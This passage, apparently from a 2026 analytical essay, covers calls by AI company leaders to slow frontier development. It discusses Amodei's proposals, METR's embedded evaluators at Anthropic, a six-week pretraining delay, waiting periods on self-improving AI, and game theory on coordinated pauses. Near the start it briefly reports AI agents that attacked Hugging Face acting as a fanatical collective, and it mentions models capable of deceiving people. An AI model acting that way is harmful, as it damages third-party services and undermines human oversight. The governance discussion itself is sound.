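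The government did little of what the letter asked. In September Trump called the alarm about AI a "hoax" and said a slowdown would only benefit China, according to Cyprus Mail's *Ten days that changed the course of AI* (2026). The United States and China agreed on a hotline for reporting AI incidents, but it can't measure or limit the speed of development. OpenAI came closest to providing a new tool when it published its perplexity scores over time and proposed them as a shared measure.

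### "We Must Pace the Frontier"

In his essay of 12 September, Amodei went further and asked for an immediate slowdown. One reason was that since the summer, AI had been helping to build its successors and progress had become drastically faster. The other was that the agents that attacked Hugging Face had behaved like a fanatical collective, and a similar collective of more capable but no better aligned agents could do catastrophic damage.

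He also explained why he had rejected a pause in 2023, the year he gave his range of 10% to 25%. The models of that time couldn't deceive people or act coherently in the world, so studying them to solve alignment would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He thinks current models would reward the extra time. This makes his record more consistent than it looks, because a high risk is no reason to wait if waiting wouldn't reduce it. (Critics could reply that a pause in 2023 would also have given governments time to prepare.)

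The essay proposes three steps:

- **Embedded evaluators:** each frontier company gives a team of outsiders the access of an employee, so that they can check its safety practices, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models.
- **Democratic coordination:** companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where competition law stands in the way.
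- **Global coordination:** democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, above all China, and take seriously the difficulty of checking that each side complies.

Anthropic committed itself only to the first. By mid-October, six employees of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had office space at Anthropic, company hardware and access to internal systems. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about risks and incidents, but can demand narrow redactions, which METR can dispute in public. METR has no access to customer data, legal advice or the design of the models, and Mowshowitz complains that this falls short of the employee-like access Anthropic promised. Reuters had reported days earlier that Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking significant control over what reviewers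 could publish.

Anthropic's decision to let METR in is better evidence of sincerity than signing a letter, because a company that was exaggerating its caution would seriously risk being exposed. But the decision is evidence about how Anthropic works, and it would make just as much sense for a company whose leaders thought the chance of extinction was tiny.

The second step has barely begun. Amodei says companies need a waiver from competition law because regulators might otherwise treat a collective slowdown as collusion, according to Hindustan Times' *Making AI safer is not impossible*. Altman replied that companies needn't wait for an exemption or a law before they start. In its November statement, OpenAI complains that it still makes important safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories work to similar standards, which implies that the industry hasn't agreed on any.

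*Who gets to set AI's speed?*, in The New Indian Express, reports that the third step would rise through four levels, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause. One level is a speed limit on AI that improves itself, modelled on the Cold War treaties that capped nuclear missiles. The article objects that satellites can count missiles, but a data centre where AI is training its successor looks from outside like one answering users' questions. Alberto notes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that China's Global Times called the essay an attempt to preserve American dominance. Apart from the hotline, the two countries had agreed on little by December that would affect the pace of AI development.

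### The six-week delay

Part 2 of the essay turned from voluntary steps to law. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) describes the essay's five principles for regulation and the steps Anthropic had taken on its own.

| Principle | What the law would require | Anthropic's nearest step so far |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Assessments before training and internal use as well as release; disclosure of serious incidents | Risk reports |
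| Testing and audits | Checks by government or approved outsiders, with power to block a model | Early work with outside testers |
| Embedded evaluators | Employee-like access for independent staff | METR's six employees |
| Waiting period | 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model helps to improve the next generation | A 14-day trial |
| Standards that rise with capability | Power to block training or deployment if safeguards are too weak | Pretraining of its next model moved from November to January |

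The waiting period interrupts the feedback from one model to the next. Suppose a new model would double the speed of research. If researchers have to work at the old speed for 14 days, they do what they could have done in seven with the new model, so they lose seven days. If the model would make research ten times faster, they lose 12.6 days. The rule therefore delays research more as AI gets better at improving itself, which is when Amodei most wants people to have time to examine it. But the delay can never exceed the two-week wait, which is a short time to understand a new kind of AI.

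The delay to pretraining lasts at least six weeks, and Anthropic says it will extend it if security and alignment aren't good enough by January. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that smaller research continues and will make up for some of the lost time. Amodei, quoted in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), called the delay "very substantial" because American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic's example had not yet slowed Google, which released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to the same article, from a partisan site hostile to the plan.

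Tech Trenches doubts that the delay means much. Nobody outside Anthropic had seen the original date, and the company had already told investors in its October prospectus that it was delaying a model by more than a month. Its products kept arriving on schedule, with new versions of two models on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading. On the day of the essay the shares rose about 7%. (Funds that track an index had to buy them that day, so the rise may have had nothing to do with Amodei.)

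Those are good reasons not to treat the delay as proof of deep fear. But a false statement in the prospectus could bring lawsuits, so Anthropic probably did postpone something. METR's staff may also be able to confirm the January date from inside. The delay is most informative when compared with the February policy, which required Anthropic to pause only if it had a significant lead. The company has now accepted a disadvantage that no rival agreed to share. Its leaders would have had little reason to do that if they thought the danger was imaginary, but even a 2% probability might have been reason enough.

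Others thought the plan was far too weak. Representative Greg Casar called for a law banning any AI too powerful for people to control, and said that he and Senator Bernie Sanders had a bill that would do this, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026).

### Whether one company could stop alone

Irving gives his 50% estimate in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026). SMARTmania reported that he thinks the companies could stop without waiting for one another. David Sacks, who thinks the fear is overblown, agrees and says laboratories that want to slow down need nobody's approval.

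They are right that a company can stop. Competition law restricts agreements between companies, not one company's decision to train its models later, and Anthropic's own delay shows that a company can act alone. It is less clear whether stopping would help. In the example at the start, a company's departure would raise the total risk if its presence had cut that risk from 20% to 18%, but would lower it if its presence had raised it to 22%.

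The writer Scott Alexander argues against demanding that careful companies stop alone. He supports a global pause but thinks it probably won't happen. Without one, he thinks humanity's best chance is for the companies at the frontier to take alignment seriously, and a campaign for careful companies to quit would leave the frontier to the others. Mowshowitz, in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, replies that anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone needs an extremely good reason not to stop, and that people who leave and raise the alarm have an obvious effect. Coxon's resignation supports the second point, since Amodei published his call for a slowdown four days later.

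The disagreement over whether a careful company should keep building AI is partly about how much its departure would raise the chance of a global pause. Suppose the company lowers the risk of catastrophe from 20% to 18% by staying, a pause would lower it to 5%, and there is no chance of a pause while the company keeps building. If its departure raises the chance of a pause from zero to x, the risk becomes (20 − 15x)%, which is below 18% if x is more than about 0.13, or 13%. A quiet exit probably wouldn't raise the chance that much, but the head of a leading laboratory might do so by shutting it down and publicly explaining why.

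Axios described the companies' situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company does better by continuing, whatever the others do. But the leaders say they would like to slow down if the others did too. A preprint by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, summarised by The New Indian Express, treats these as separate cases. In one, both players race regardless. In another, called Trust, both would rather pause but each is afraid of being the only one to do so. The larger the loss a player expects from losing control, the more attractive a joint pause becomes, so a leader who really gives catastrophe a 10% to 25% chance should usually be in the Trust case.

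A binding promise to stop if every major rival stops and inspectors can confirm it would test a leader's belief better than any of the pauses so far. A leader who wants to stop but won't do so alone loses nothing by signing. He carries on as before if the rivals refuse, and gets the result he wanted if they accept. A leader who was only pretending to be afraid would have to worry that they might accept. Clark and Favaro's proposal and OpenAI's statement that it would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of it are both in line with such a promise, but neither binds anyone.

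Amodei might not sign an agreement for a verified worldwide pause. He writes that stopping or pausing is "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might develop powerful AI first, because the benefits are great, and because he thinks safe AI is possible. He adds that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop", but doesn't say what evidence would change his mind. A verified worldwide pause would remove only the first of these reasons. Mowshowitz wants him to say whether he would support a pause that included everyone. If he would, he keeps building because of what others are doing; otherwise, he is building because he thinks the benefits are worth the remaining risk, and he should give the public an estimate of that risk.
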